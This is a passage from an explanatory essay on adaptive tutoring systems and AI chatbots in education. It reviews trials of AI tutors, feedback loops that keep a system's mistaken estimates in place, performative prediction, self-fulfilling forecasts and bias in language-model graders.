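The exam gain may not apply to everyone. It was 0.22 among beginners and close to zero among students who already knew some Python, although the difference between those estimates was not quite significant. All the students had also volunteered for a course that could help their university applications. Chung and colleagues list three earlier trials, with 73, 92 and 212 students, that compared adaptive problem selection with an ascending order of difficulty. None found a significant difference in test scores. Those results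 don't contradict the Taipei result, because even the largest trial would usually have missed an effect of 0.15.

### When help raises the practice score

Help can raise success in practice even more than easy problems do. The Hechinger Report's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* (2024) describes an experiment that University of Pennsylvania researchers ran in the autumn of 2023 with nearly a thousand Turkish high school students. Teachers reviewed a mathematics topic, and then each class practised in one of three ways, assigned at random. Some classes had a chatbot based on GPT-4 that worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others had a version with the correct solutions and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. The rest had no AI. All the students then took a test without help. They went through this cycle four times, with a new topic each time.

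| Compared with students without AI | Practice problems solved | Score on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Hint-giving chatbot | 127% more | no difference |

These are relative changes, not percentage points. Students without AI had the least success in practice, but on the test they did as well as those who had used the hint-giving chatbot and better than those who had used the ordinary one. The practice score was a poor measure of learning because it measured the student and the chatbot together. Many students asked the chatbot for the answer, and that answer counted as much as one they had worked out themselves.

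Bailey regards the hint-giving version as the more important finding, because better instructions to the chatbot largely removed the harm. That is fair, but removing harm is much less than the benefit a 127% improvement in practice would suggest. The ordinary chatbot was also wrong about half the time, so the 17% loss may not apply to newer models. But better models would not necessarily help, because a chatbot that is always right gives students even less reason to work anything out. The tests also came soon after practice, so they show what students could do alone but not how much they remembered weeks later.

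The students didn't notice the problem. Those with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the hint-giving version thought they had done better on the test. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) reports that a review of 52 randomised and quasi-experimental studies by Stanford researchers also found that students can think they are learning more with AI when they are not. Satisfaction surveys are therefore a poor replacement for practice scores.

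One improvement is to count only what students do after the help stops. According to *The summer of the AI tutor* (2026), Khan Academy now tracks "next-item correctness", or whether a student can solve the next problem alone after getting AI help. This measure would give no credit for an answer the chatbot supplied. But a tutor could still raise the score by making the next problem easier, and the measure covers only the next few minutes. In *One Click Away*, the gain was clear on the next question but not on the test a week later.

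*Making AI Tutoring Productive*, by Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, reports a much larger trial that points the same way. It involved more than 6,000 middle school students in Hamilton County, where the Khanmigo trial also took place. The researchers randomised whether the practice software included AI help and whether students had to show mastery before moving on. Students with AI help worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but answered a larger share of them correctly. This difference in accuracy is hard to interpret because the two groups did not reach the same questions. On a test a week later, the most encouraging gains came from combining AI help with the mastery rule, but they were only marginally significant and mostly on material the students had practised.

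Other experiments are more favourable to AI tutors. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports that randomly giving some of 334 university students an AI tutor alongside a textbook improved their learning. Playtech's *AI la facultate* describes a Harvard experiment in which 194 physics students each took one lesson with a purpose-built AI tutor and another in class. The median score on the tests after the lessons was 4.5 with the tutor and 3.5 in class. These tests measure performance in Soderstrom and Bjork's sense, so the Harvard result would be more convincing with another test a month later.

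### The disputed trial in Maryland

In autumn 2025 the University of Maryland tested a chatbot that drew on each course's materials. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the trial, which randomly assigned 30 instructors, with 2,379 students, either to add the chatbot to their classes or to teach as usual. Among sections of the same course, access to the chatbot lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and activity on the university's learning platform by 0.90 standard deviations. The estimated loss in grades was larger for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

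Playtech reports that only 14.63% of students with access to the chatbot ever tried it, and about 40% of those had just one session. Nearly three-quarters of their requests were for direct answers, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% were for feedback on the students' own work.

Bartanen (2026) argues in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that usage was too low for such large effects to be plausible. He also objects to the word "tutoring", because only two instructors ended the term with the chatbot set to guide students towards an answer.

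A rough calculation supports him. The grade difference was 4.12 points out of 100. If the chatbot affected only the students who used it, and about 15% did, each user's grade would have had to fall by about 28 points and their platform activity by about six standard deviations. Neither is believable, so the results can't measure how using this chatbot affects a student.

Access to the chatbot might still have affected students who never opened it. In Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI…* (2026), Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost, who co-wrote the study, suggests that offering the chatbot may have signalled that AI was acceptable and so led students to use other AI tools. This is possible, but most students already knew about ChatGPT, and the signal would have had to change the habits of a large part of the class to explain the result.

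The gap may also be due to chance in which instructors were assigned to each group. There were thousands of students but only about 15 instructors per group, and instructors differ in how strictly they grade and how much they use the learning platform. A few strict graders in one group could produce a gap of several points. According to Playtech, the estimated loss in the full sample was 2.88 points, which was not significant at the 5% level. The two groups also did not differ significantly in the share of assignments they handed in.

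The trial gives universities reason not to expect higher grades from just turning on such a chatbot. It is weak evidence that AI tutoring harms learning, and the Turkish experiment is much stronger. Final grades are also an indirect measure of learning, because they depend on the instructor's standards. A common exam would have held both groups to the same standards.

### What early practice data can predict

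Practice data can still help predict how students will do on later tests. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Role of Intelligent Tutors in K-12 Education* (2025) reports a study of a reading game for children in Uganda and two mathematics tutors in US middle schools. Gao and colleagues trained models on each student's first two to five hours of use. The models predicted fairly well which students would finish in the top or bottom fifth on an outside test months later, but not their exact scores. A student's success rate and average number of attempts per problem were among the most useful features on all three platforms.

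The early data predicted about as well as a separate pretest, which is a strong result. The success rate probably predicts so well largely because, like a pretest, it reflects what students already knew or how quickly they learn. An easier pretest in September would not be expected to improve students' results in June. Likewise, serving easier problems in the first few hours raises the success rate without changing what students knew when they arrived.

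A school can still use such forecasts to skip the pretest and spend the time teaching. It can also ask a teacher to look at the students who seem likely to finish in the bottom fifth, as Gao suggests, although someone still has to find out what help works for them. In a randomised trial, researchers can use early data to adjust for differences in students' starting points, as long as the data come from before the groups' treatment differed.

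Judging a new version of the tutor by its early data is much riskier. Suppose developers fit a forecasting model while students in the constructed school work on the standard problems, and then switch everyone to the easier ones. Average practice success rises from 70% to 85%, and the model forecasts an average test score of 75%. The students will average only 55%, and the developers won't find out until the final test. The model may still rank the students correctly, so checking only its ranking would not reveal the mistake.

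## Feedback loops that confirm the error

In the constructed school, the platform now gives every student hard problem sets, and 60% pass instead of the 78% it had estimated. Because no student gets easy sets any more, the developers have no new data on them, and the old estimate of 56% stays in place. Since 60% is still higher than 56%, the platform keeps assigning hard sets, even though 65% of students would pass if everyone got easy ones.

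Retraining doesn't break this feedback loop. If the developers keep the old records and add 2,000 new ones each year, the estimate for hard sets falls to 66% after one year and to about 64% after two. It will keep approaching 60% but never fall to 56%, and the school will keep losing passes every year.

The platform began by overrating hard sets by 18 points and underrating easy sets by 9. Assigning hard sets corrects the overestimate, but only assigning easy sets could correct the underestimate. If just 50% of students had passed with hard sets, the estimate would have dropped below 56% after two years. The platform would then have switched to easy sets, and the results would have corrected its underestimate. A system that always picks the action with the best record tends to correct its overestimates, but it may never correct an underestimate. Giving a few students easy sets, a form of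 exploration, would supply the missing results.

Predictive policing can create the same kind of feedback loop. The software forecasts crime from past records, police patrol the places it picks, and the incidents they observe there become new records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and Neville, 2017) models this process mathematically and proves that the software can keep sending police back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rates. Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, but they don't remove it unless someone also changes the data that go into the software. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) cites Kristian Lum and William Isaac's finding that PredPol, a widely used program, identified predominantly Black neighbourhoods as crime hotspots, and that new arrests there then became training data.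 The 2017 proof explains how such a loop can arise, but it doesn't measure how badly any city's patrols have been misdirected.

### What the decision changes

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts loops by the part of the system that a decision changes. The platform's feedback loop runs through its training data, because its decisions determine which results it can learn from. The table gives a tutoring example of each kind of loop.

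| What the decision changes | Name of the loop | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the system | Sampling | Wordy problems put off slow readers, who stop using the tutor. The next version learns from faster readers and suits slow readers even less. |
| The person | Individual | The tutor underestimates a student and gives her only easy problems, so she falls behind. |
| A recorded feature | Feature | The tutor shows hints automatically to students with low estimates, then counts each hint against them. |
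| The outcome | Outcome | The tutor expects a student to fail Friday's quiz and moves her to an easier topic. She misses the practice she needed and fails. |
| The training data | ML model | The platform assigns only hard sets and gets no new results on easy ones. |

The repair depends on the kind of loop. The student with too many automatic hints knows as much as she did before, so correcting her record is enough. The student with only easy problems has fallen behind, and correcting her record will not make up for the lessons she missed. Several loops can also run at once. While this second student falls behind, the logs also contain no evidence of how she would have done on harder problems.

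Students' own choices can contribute to a loop. *Temporal Smoothness Doubly Robust Learning for Debiased Knowledge Tracing* (2026) describes how students skip some problems, depending on their ability and the problem's difficulty, so the logs hold a biased sample of what they can do. A student model trained on these logs makes biased estimates, which the tutor uses to recommend the next problems. And if a class discovers that a few deliberate mistakes bring easier homework, some students will make them. Pagan and colleagues call this second kind of loop adversarial.

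Some feedback loops correct the error. Pagan and colleagues simulated a website that recommends content to 1,000 users and estimates their interest from past clicks. It initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. New clicks gradually replaced the faulty data, and the error disappeared. In another simulation, users left if the site didn't recommend the content to them, and newcomers tended to come from the larger group. One group shrank from 504 users to 89.

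Tutoring software can correct its own errors. An Elo rating that starts too low will recover as the student answers more problems, provided her answers accurately reflect what she knows. If the software keeps misreading her answers, they will hold the rating down.

### A stable model can be a bad one

When retraining no longer changes a model, developers may take this as a sign that the model is right. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give reasons not to. They study predictions that influence the outcomes they forecast, and call them performative. Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that result when people act on that model. The model's performative risk is its average error on the data that its own use produces:

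PR(θ) = average of loss(Z; θ) over cases Z from D(θ)

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all the models the developers could choose. A performatively stable model meets a different condition:

θ_stable = the θ that minimises the average of loss(Z; θ) over cases Z from D(θ_stable)

This formula tests every candidate on the data the stable model produces, not the data the candidate itself would produce. Developers do the same when they retrain on last year's logs, so retraining a stable model returns the same model.

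Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same mathematics can describe a school. Suppose half the students are strong and half are weak, and that without forecasts 70% of the strong students and 30% of the weak ones pass. Teachers then give more attention to students with good forecasts and less to those with bad ones. This moves each group's pass rate away from 50% by a fifth of the gap between its forecast and 50%.

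A model trained on the old data forecasts that 70% of strong students and 30% of weak ones will pass. Once teachers act on these forecasts, the pass rates become 74% and 26%. The developers retrain the model on these results, and its new forecasts shift the rates to 74.8% and 25.2%. After a few more rounds, the rates settle at 75% and 25%. The forecasts are now exactly right, and retraining changes nothing. But the forecasts have lowered the weak students' pass rate by 5 points.

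If the two groups' pass rates start μ above and below 50%, and forecasts influence results with strength ε, the stable forecasts are μ/(1 − ε) away from 50% and the optimal ones are μ/(1 − 2ε) away. With μ and ε both at 0.2, these distances are 0.25 and 0.33. The optimal model therefore forecasts pass rates of 83% and 17%, although the actual rates would be 77% and 23%. Its average squared error is still slightly lower than the stable model's, 0.183 against 0.188, because its exaggerated forecasts push the pass rates further from 50%, which makes the results easier to predict.

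The optimal model would be even worse for weak students than the stable one, because "optimal" here refers only to prediction error. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, warn that stable models can be far from optimal in this sense, and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that, in general, neither stability nor optimality implies the other. Neither property measures how many students pass, which gives a school another reason for caution.

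Perdomo and colleagues also prove that retraining leads to a stable model close to the optimal one if the measure of error is well behaved and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. The platform that gives everyone the set with the higher estimate doesn't meet this condition, because a tiny change in an estimate can switch the whole school from hard sets to easy ones. Its model is nevertheless stable once the estimate for hard sets reaches 60%, because that estimate is right and the platform collects no new data on easy sets that would correct the wrong estimate for them.

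### Forecasts that come true and forecasts that prevent themselves

In the school with the biased attention, the forecasts helped to bring about the results they predicted. Other forecasts help to prevent the results they predict. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, compare two kinds of hospital software. A forecast that a patient will die can be self-fulfilling if it leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient then dies. A forecast that a patient will soon be back in hospital can be self-negating, or self-defeating, if it leads to follow-up care that keeps her at home.

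If a tutor predicts that a student will fail and arranges help that works, the student passes and the prediction turns out wrong. Useful early warnings in a school should therefore often be wrong, and a drop in their accuracy can be a sign of success.

It is more worrying when acting on a model's predictions harms people and also makes the predictions more accurate. Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues, in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life because of its side effects. The hospital reserves the treatment for patients whom a model expects to live longest, who tend to have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it would have helped. They die sooner, as the model predicted,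 and the gap in survival between the two groups grows. As a result, the model ranks patients more accurately than it did before its use harmed them.

A school could make the same mistake. Suppose it has equal numbers of strong and weak students, all of whom have a human tutor. With that help, 80% of strong students and 50% of weak ones pass. Without it, the strong students would do just as well, but only 30% of the weak ones would pass. To save money, the school keeps tutoring only for students whose chance of passing is above 60%, as predicted by a model. Out of every 100 weak students, 20 who would have passed now fail. But the model's AUC rises from 0.66 to 0.75, because the wider gap between the two groups' pass rates makes it easier to predict who will pass.

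If the school had started with no tutoring and used the forecasts to give it to weak students, these changes would be reversed. The AUC would fall from 0.75 to 0.66, while 20 more of every 100 weak students would pass. Developers who judged the model by its AUC alone would keep the harmful policy and drop the helpful one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found in simulations that harmful policies can raise the AUC by more than 0.1, even when the treatment's effects are not extreme.

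Calibration is a better warning sign than AUC here. A model is calibrated if its forecasts match the actual rates, so that half of the students with a forecast of 50% pass. In the school that cut tutoring, weak students had a forecast of 50%, but only 30% passed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after people start using it, it is of no use for their decisions. Either it changed nobody's treatment, or it changed treatment only for people on whom the treatment had no effect. Their proof covers a simple setting in which either everyone or no one got the treatment beforehand.

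A loss of calibration shows that outcomes have changed, but not whether they have improved. The school that introduced tutoring for weak students would also see a 20-point mismatch, with a forecast of 30% and a result of 50%. Retraining also removes the mismatch that would warn the school of a change. After the cut in tutoring, a retrained model would forecast 80% and 30%, the school would keep withholding tutoring from weak students, and the forecasts would be right every year.

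### Rapid guessing on Umíme

Pelánek describes a real loop on Umíme, the Czech system he helped to develop, between students who guessed and the mastery rule. It worked in four steps:

1. In some topics, many students clicked through the questions quickly without trying to solve them.
2. The system estimated how long each task took from students' response times, so the guesses lowered its estimates.
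3. The mastery rule gave less credit for tasks that seemed quick, so students progressed more slowly.
4. Slow progress frustrated the students, who guessed even more.

To see why the third step slows students down, suppose a topic requires right answers worth ten minutes of work. If the system estimates that each task takes 30 seconds, a student needs 20 right answers. If other students' guessing lowers the estimate to 15 seconds, she needs 40, even if she never guesses.

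In some topics, rapid guesses eventually made up nearly half of all attempts, and students could not reach mastery in a reasonable time. The developers added a detector for rapid guesses and made the time estimates more stable, which Pelánek says was not very difficult. The loop was harder to find than to fix because each part worked as its designers intended.

The system treated short response times as a property of the tasks, but they were partly students' reaction to its mastery rule. Predicting response times more accurately would not have helped, since students were in fact answering quickly. Pelánek's account is short and doesn't measure how much learning students lost because of the loop, but it is direct evidence that a tutor can cause behaviour that then skews its estimates. He adds that loops can also distort comparisons between student models, because the model that runs a tutor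 influences the data developers later use to test it.

### A grader that rejects correct answers

Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning*, study a loop that could arise when a language model marks students' written answers. The model might sometimes reject a student's correct answer because of her second-language grammar. The tutor would then take the mark as evidence that she doesn't know the material and give her easier problems. If she learned less from those, her knowledge would move towards the tutor's low estimate. Kamalov and colleagues call this algorithmic drift.

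Their mathematical model uses a tutor that aims for a fixed success rate, p*. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the Rasch formula solved for the chance of a right answer. If the grader rejects a share ε of a student's correct answers, the tutor adjusts the difficulty until

(1 − ε) × σ(ability − difficulty) = p*

If the software targets a success rate of p* and the grader rejects a fraction ε of a student's correct answers, her true success rate is p*/(1 − ε). With a 50% target and 5% of her correct answers rejected, she actually gets 52.6% right, on problems that are 0.105 logits easier than they should be. Her logged success rate is 50%, the same as everyone else's, so the policy appears to be working.

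The next step concerns learning. The theorem assumes that a student learns only while the gap between her ability and the problem's difficulty is smaller than some width ω, and slowly forgets otherwise. She therefore keeps learning as long as p*/(1 − ε) is below σ(ω). Solving for ε gives the threshold:

ε* = 1 − p*/σ(ω)

Below the threshold, an affected student gets easier problems but still learns, while above it she stops learning and her ability declines. The simulation in the same paper uses a width of 0.12 and in effect aims for 50% success, so σ(0.12) is 0.530 and the threshold is 1 − 0.5/0.530, or about 5.7%.

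Kamalov and colleagues are inconsistent about where the threshold lies, putting it at a "low-double-digit" error rate in one passage and at about 4% in others. They describe an error rate of 5% as just above the threshold in one place and just below it in another. Part of the inconsistency seems to come from using two versions of the Rasch curve. The theorem uses a slope of 1, which gives 5.7%, but the simulation uses a slope of 0.7, which gives 1 − 0.5/σ(0.7 × 0.12), or 4.0%. The simulation also replaces the sharp limit on learning with a gradual one, which they say moves the collapse to about 8.2%, still below double digits.

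The exact threshold would be a poor guide to real tutors even without these inconsistencies. With a width of 0.12, students in the theorem learn only from problems they have a 47% to 53% chance of getting right. They would learn nothing at Math Garden's target of 75%, even with a perfect grader. The claim that grading errors lead to easier problems doesn't depend on this narrow range. A tutor that aims for 75% and rejects 5% of a student's correct answers will give her problems that are about 0.22 too easy on the Rasch scale.

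### What the simulated students lost

To see how much harm the loop could do, Kamalov and colleagues simulated 10,000 students who each worked through 100 problems. All started from the same spread of abilities, with an average of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The grader marked four-fifths of the students accurately and rejected 5% of correct answers from the other fifth. The accurately marked students finished with an average ability of 0.922. The others finished with an average of 0.884, so they had gained about 9% less.

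The tutor's estimates were off by much more than this difference. It put the affected students at 0.593, which is 0.291 too low. It also put the others at 0.682, which is 0.240 too low, because its estimates lagged behind everyone's progress. Most of the underestimate for the affected students was therefore unrelated to language.

A wrong starting estimate did little lasting damage. When the researchers set the tutor's initial estimates 0.2 too high or too low, the final gap between the groups stayed between 0.031 and 0.044, because the starting values stopped affecting its estimates within a few dozen problems. The tutor could not recover from the grader's errors in the same way, because the grader kept making them.

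The researchers then varied the error rate and tested a remedy that occasionally gives harder problems as probes to students whose estimates stay low. The table shows the average final ability of affected students. The 0% row is also a good guide to the final ability of students whom the grader marks correctly.

| Correct answers rejected | Without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.922 | 0.975 |
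| 1% | 0.916 | 0.975 |
| 5% | 0.884 | 0.972 |
| 10% | 0.833 | 0.962 |
| 20% | 0.715 | 0.929 |
| 30% | 0.616 | 0.881 |

The losses without probes are large at high error rates, but they grow gradually. The simulated students keep learning at error rates above 5%, although Kamalov and colleagues regard the steeper losses there as a sign of the threshold. Even at 30%, the students' average ability rises from 0.5 to 0.616. If they had learned nothing and forgotten at the model's rate, it would have fallen to about 0.41. In a version with the theorem's sharp limit on learning, the gap at an error rate of 5% was still only 0.041. One likely reason is that the simulated tutor changes its estimate by about 0.1 after every answer, so some of its problems are at the right difficulty by chance.

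Two other variations show how much the result depends on the assumptions. When students learned a quarter as fast from badly matched problems, instead of learning almost nothing, the gap at a 5% error rate fell from 0.038 to 0.008. When the researchers replaced the simple tutor with deep knowledge tracing, the affected students lost no ability at 5% or 10%, but the gap was 0.025 at 20% and 0.086 at 30%. In both variations the tutor still underestimated the affected students, so their records could be unfair even if they learned as much as everyone else.

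### Probes against ordinary exploration

The remedy, which Kamalov and colleagues call the temporal fairness stabilizer, detects students who stay behind. If a student's estimate is more than 0.10 below that of a typical classmate for five problems in a row, the tutor gives her a problem 0.10 harder than her estimate. If she gets it right, the tutor raises her estimate to that level. The researchers compared the stabilizer with three standard kinds of exploration, at an error rate of 5%.

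| Policy | Final ability of affected students | Gap to other students |
|---|---|---|
| No exploration | 0.884 | 0.038 |
| Random difficulty one time in ten | 0.888 | 0.035 |
| Optimism about rarely tried material (UCB) | 0.901 | 0.018 |
| Random draws from the tutor's current beliefs (Thompson sampling) | 0.836 | 0.019 |
| Probes | 0.972 | 0.003 |

A smaller gap can be misleading on its own. Thompson sampling halved the gap, but only by making the problems too easy for everyone, and the figure for students with accurate marks fell from 0.922 to 0.856. Kamalov and colleagues conclude that ordinary exploration can't replace a remedy aimed at unfair marks, because the same biased grader marks the extra problems that exploration assigns.

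The probes also go through that grader, and they probably work for a more general reason. In the main simulation, a pass raises the student's estimate and a failure doesn't lower it, so the probes push estimates up, which helps when the tutor underestimates nearly everyone. Students with accurate marks gained 0.053 from the probes, more than the 0.038 that the affected group had lost to the grader's errors.

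A single probe also gives little information about the student. On the simulation's Rasch curve, a student whom the tutor estimates correctly has a 48% chance of passing, and one whom it underestimates by 0.30 has a 53% chance. Probes would help less if the tutor already tracked students well, and they might do harm if it often overrated students.

The researchers tested some side effects of the probes. Nearly half of the probes ended in failure. Even when the simulated students learned nothing for five problems after each failure and the tutor lowered its estimates for them, the affected group finished at 0.947. Real students might react differently, for instance by giving up on the software, which the simulated students could not do.

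Running the remedy through many rounds is still a strength of the study, because a test on a fixed set of old logs can't reveal whether a remedy fails after repeated retraining. In *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) cite simulations in which remedies that worked at first failed in this way. They screened 347 papers and found only 24 that tested a remedy for bias while the model kept learning from the results of its own decisions.

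### Do real graders make this error?

Kamalov and colleagues tested three small open language models as graders. They wrote 40 correct and 20 incorrect answers to basic science and mathematics questions, each in standard American English and again with typical second-language features, such as missing articles. They told the models to ignore grammar and judge only understanding.

All three graders (Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-4-mini and Mistral-7B) accepted every correct answer in standard English. Qwen2.5-7B rejected 2 of the 40 correct answers in second-language English, and the other two rejected none. The 5% error rate in the main simulation therefore matches Qwen2.5-7B's rate, which is based on two rejected answers.

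Two rejections are very little evidence. If grammar made no difference and two answers got different marks in their two versions, the second-language version would get the lower mark both times in a quarter of cases and the higher mark both times in another quarter, which gives the p-value of 0.5. Taken alone, 2 out of 40 is compatible with a true rejection rate from below 1% to about 17%. In the simulation, harm rises from almost none at the low end of that range to a lot at the high end.

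Qwen's confidence gives somewhat stronger evidence. The probability it assigned to "correct" was lower for the second-language version on 95% of the items, by an average of 5.5 percentage points (p = 0.043). The average difference was about 0.1 points for each of the other two graders. Qwen probably reacts to the grammar, but it is uncertain how often this changes a mark. The researchers also wrote all the answers, so real students' answers might be rejected more or less often.

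An average can also hide students who fare much worse. In one simulation, the grader's error rate averaged 5% but varied from student to student. The most affected fifth lost about 16% of their correct answers and finished 0.137 behind the others.

Kamalov and colleagues say that nobody has yet shown this loop in a working tutoring system. They suggest looking for it in logs from platforms such as ASSISTments, by checking whether students whose writing has second-language features move through the curriculum more slowly. Slower progress alone would not prove that the grader was at fault, because these students may also find the lessons harder to read. A more direct check would be to have people re-mark a sample of the answers the grader rejected, without telling them the grader's marks.

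## Whether a system learns causes by acting

An adaptive tutor acts on students all day and records what they do next, so one might expect it to find and correct its own causal errors. The argument goes like this:

1. Experiments reveal causes.
2. An adaptive tutor tries actions on students and records the results.
3. It therefore learns the effects of its actions as it goes.

A tutor can act and record the results without learning causes. Randomised experiments reveal causes because the students who get one action are comparable with those who get another, whereas a tutor usually gives students different actions because the students differ. The platform that gave everyone hard sets acted on 2,000 students a year and never learned that easy sets would have produced more passes.

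### What a platform knows about its own choices

The argument is partly right, because a platform can record everything that went into its own decisions. Suppose a tutor gives a review lesson to a random 80% of students with estimates below 0.50 and a random 20% of the rest. A student who sleeps badly may have a lower estimate, which makes her more likely to get the review. But among students below 0.50, chance alone decides who gets it, so comparing those who got it with those who didn't shows its effect on them, even though nobody recorded sleep.

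This works only if the platform stores the estimate the tutor used for each decision. If developers recompute the estimates later with a newer student model, some students will move to the other side of 0.50. The comparison will then mix students who had an 80% chance of review with students who had a 20% chance.

The first section's strict rule gives the review to every student below 0.50 and to nobody else, so it allows no such comparison. Suppose the pass rate without the review rises steadily from 60% at an estimate of 0.50 to 76% at 0.70, and 52% of students at 0.30 pass with the review. If the trend without the review continued below 0.50, the pass rate would be 44% at 0.30, and the review would seem to add 8 points. But if the rate fell more slowly below 0.50, it could be 52% at 0.30, meaning the review does nothing, or 56%, meaning it does harm. All three possibilities fit the logs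 equally well. Comparing students just above and just below 0.50, as in Wisconsin, can estimate the effect near the cutoff but not at 0.30.

Students and teachers also make choices for reasons that the platform doesn't record. If the platform recommends a challenge problem to randomly chosen students, researchers can use its logs to measure the effect of the recommendation. The effect of doing the problem is harder to measure, because the students who accept may be the confident ones.

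The result that matters may also arrive months later. A tutor that makes 20 choices a day for 150 school days makes 3,000 choices before an exam score comes in. If one of those choices changes the score by 0.001 standard deviations, a trial of that choice alone would need about 31 million students to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The Taipei researchers avoided this problem by randomising the whole sequence of problems, but they needed a five-month course to compare two policies. Developers who want faster results often measure the student's next answer instead, which may be a poor proxy for the exam score.

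### Habits that hide a missing cue

A system that once tried many actions can still come to rely on a misleading pattern. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) describe how this happens in reinforcement learning, where software finds a policy by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. They call the problem policy confounding.

In one task, a program starts at one end of a small maze and gets a green or purple signal that indicates which of two goals at the far end is the right one. It gains 1 point for reaching the right goal, and loses 1 point for reaching the wrong one and 0.1 points for every step. The program sees the signal only at the start, but it can store past observations.

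While the program is still wandering about, it needs the stored signal to choose a goal. Later it settles on an upper path after green signals and a lower path after purple ones. From then on its location gives the signal away, so it can ignore the signal and still reach the right goal every time. If both signals are equally common, then

P(signal was green | on the upper path, usual policy) = 1

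P(signal was green | do(place the program on the upper path)) = 0.5

The policy itself creates the correlation between the location and the signal. To test whether programs relied on this correlation, the researchers added a patch of ice that pushed the programs from one path to the other. Programs trained with PPO, a method that learns only from runs of the current policy, could no longer choose the right goal. They had done better on the ice earlier in training, before their behavior became regular.

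In another task, the program has to pick up a key at the start of a corridor and open a door at the end. During training it always has the key by the time it gets near the door, so it can use its location as a sign that it has the key. When the researchers started it near the door without the key, it failed.

A tutor could make a similar mistake with a student who joins the school in January. If the tutor has always taught fractions in October, it can predict students' answers in January well without checking whether they have done the fractions lessons. A newcomer who missed those lessons may get problems she can't start.

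Older data helped in these experiments. DQN, a method that also learns from stored runs of earlier policies, did well in all three of Suau and colleagues' tasks. But when they cut its store in the maze from 100,000 experiences to 10,000, recent runs filled it and performance on the ice got worse. Keeping one action in ten random prevented this decline. A tutor retrained only on last term's logs is in a similar position to DQN with the small store.

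Random actions don't always solve the problem, though. Replacing 20% of the program's actions with random ones prevented the problem for PPO in the maze but not in the corridor, perhaps because a few random steps seldom bring a program to the door without the key. These tasks are all tiny grids, and Suau and colleagues leave open how common the problem is in realistic settings.

*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) found a related weakness in language models that store notes on past tasks and consult them later. On a set of simulated household tasks, adding a memory system called A-Mem raised Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy from 52% to 76%. But on tests where an unrecorded common cause produced a spurious correlation, the model relied on that correlation in 62% of cases with A-Mem, compared with 7% without it.

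Some of this rise is unsurprising, because a model without memory can't follow a pattern stored there. The researchers also built the tests to trigger the error, so 62% doesn't estimate how often it occurs in ordinary use. But the model's actions produce its next notes, so acting on a false pattern can add notes that seem to confirm it. A chatbot tutor that keeps notes on its students could have the same problem.

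### Copying good teachers

A tutor could imitate good teachers instead of learning from its own actions, but this can also go wrong. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a program that learns to drive by predicting what a human driver will do from pictures of the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the program learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded driving well, but on the road it doesn't brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only once the car is already braking.

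The same fault could arise in a school. Suppose teachers assign review lessons, and the platform displays a "review week" banner as soon as they do. A model trained to predict the teachers' choices from the screen will learn to associate reviews with the banner. When the model replaces the teachers, nobody assigns the review that would make the banner appear, so the model never assigns one either.

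De Haan and colleagues found that extra information could make imitation worse. When they displayed the previous action on the screen in the video game Pong, a program trained to imitate an expert predicted the expert's recorded moves better but scored lower when it played. They also cite driving experiments by Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game, where a program that could use the car's past positions predicted the recorded driving better than one that couldn't. But it drove about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other. The collision figures varied widely, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

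*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on programs that repeat the previous action. If a teacher changes the topic after every twentieth problem, a model that always predicts "same topic as before" is right 95% of the time, but as a tutor it would never change the topic.

This error, known as causal confusion, is a mistake about what causes the teacher's decisions. Correcting it doesn't correct a learned causal error, which is a mistake about how those decisions affect students. In the constructed school with hard and easy sets, a system that imitated the teachers perfectly would produce 1,340 passes, as the teachers did, while the best assignment would produce 1,400.

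The remedies for causal confusion support part of the argument from acting. De Haan and colleagues trained a set of policies that each ignored different features, then either ran them or asked an expert what to do in situations where the policies disagreed. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues varied the starting state of two simulated control systems to find features that the program should ignore. In both cases, the researchers chose actions that would help separate causes from mere correlates, which a tutor does not do if it only picks the action it expects to work best.

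### What the causal-model theorem requires

A mathematical result appears to offer more support. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that a program that makes good decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The changes include setting any variable to a fixed value, shifting its values, and mixing such changes at random. The program receives a description of each change but gets no chance to retrain.

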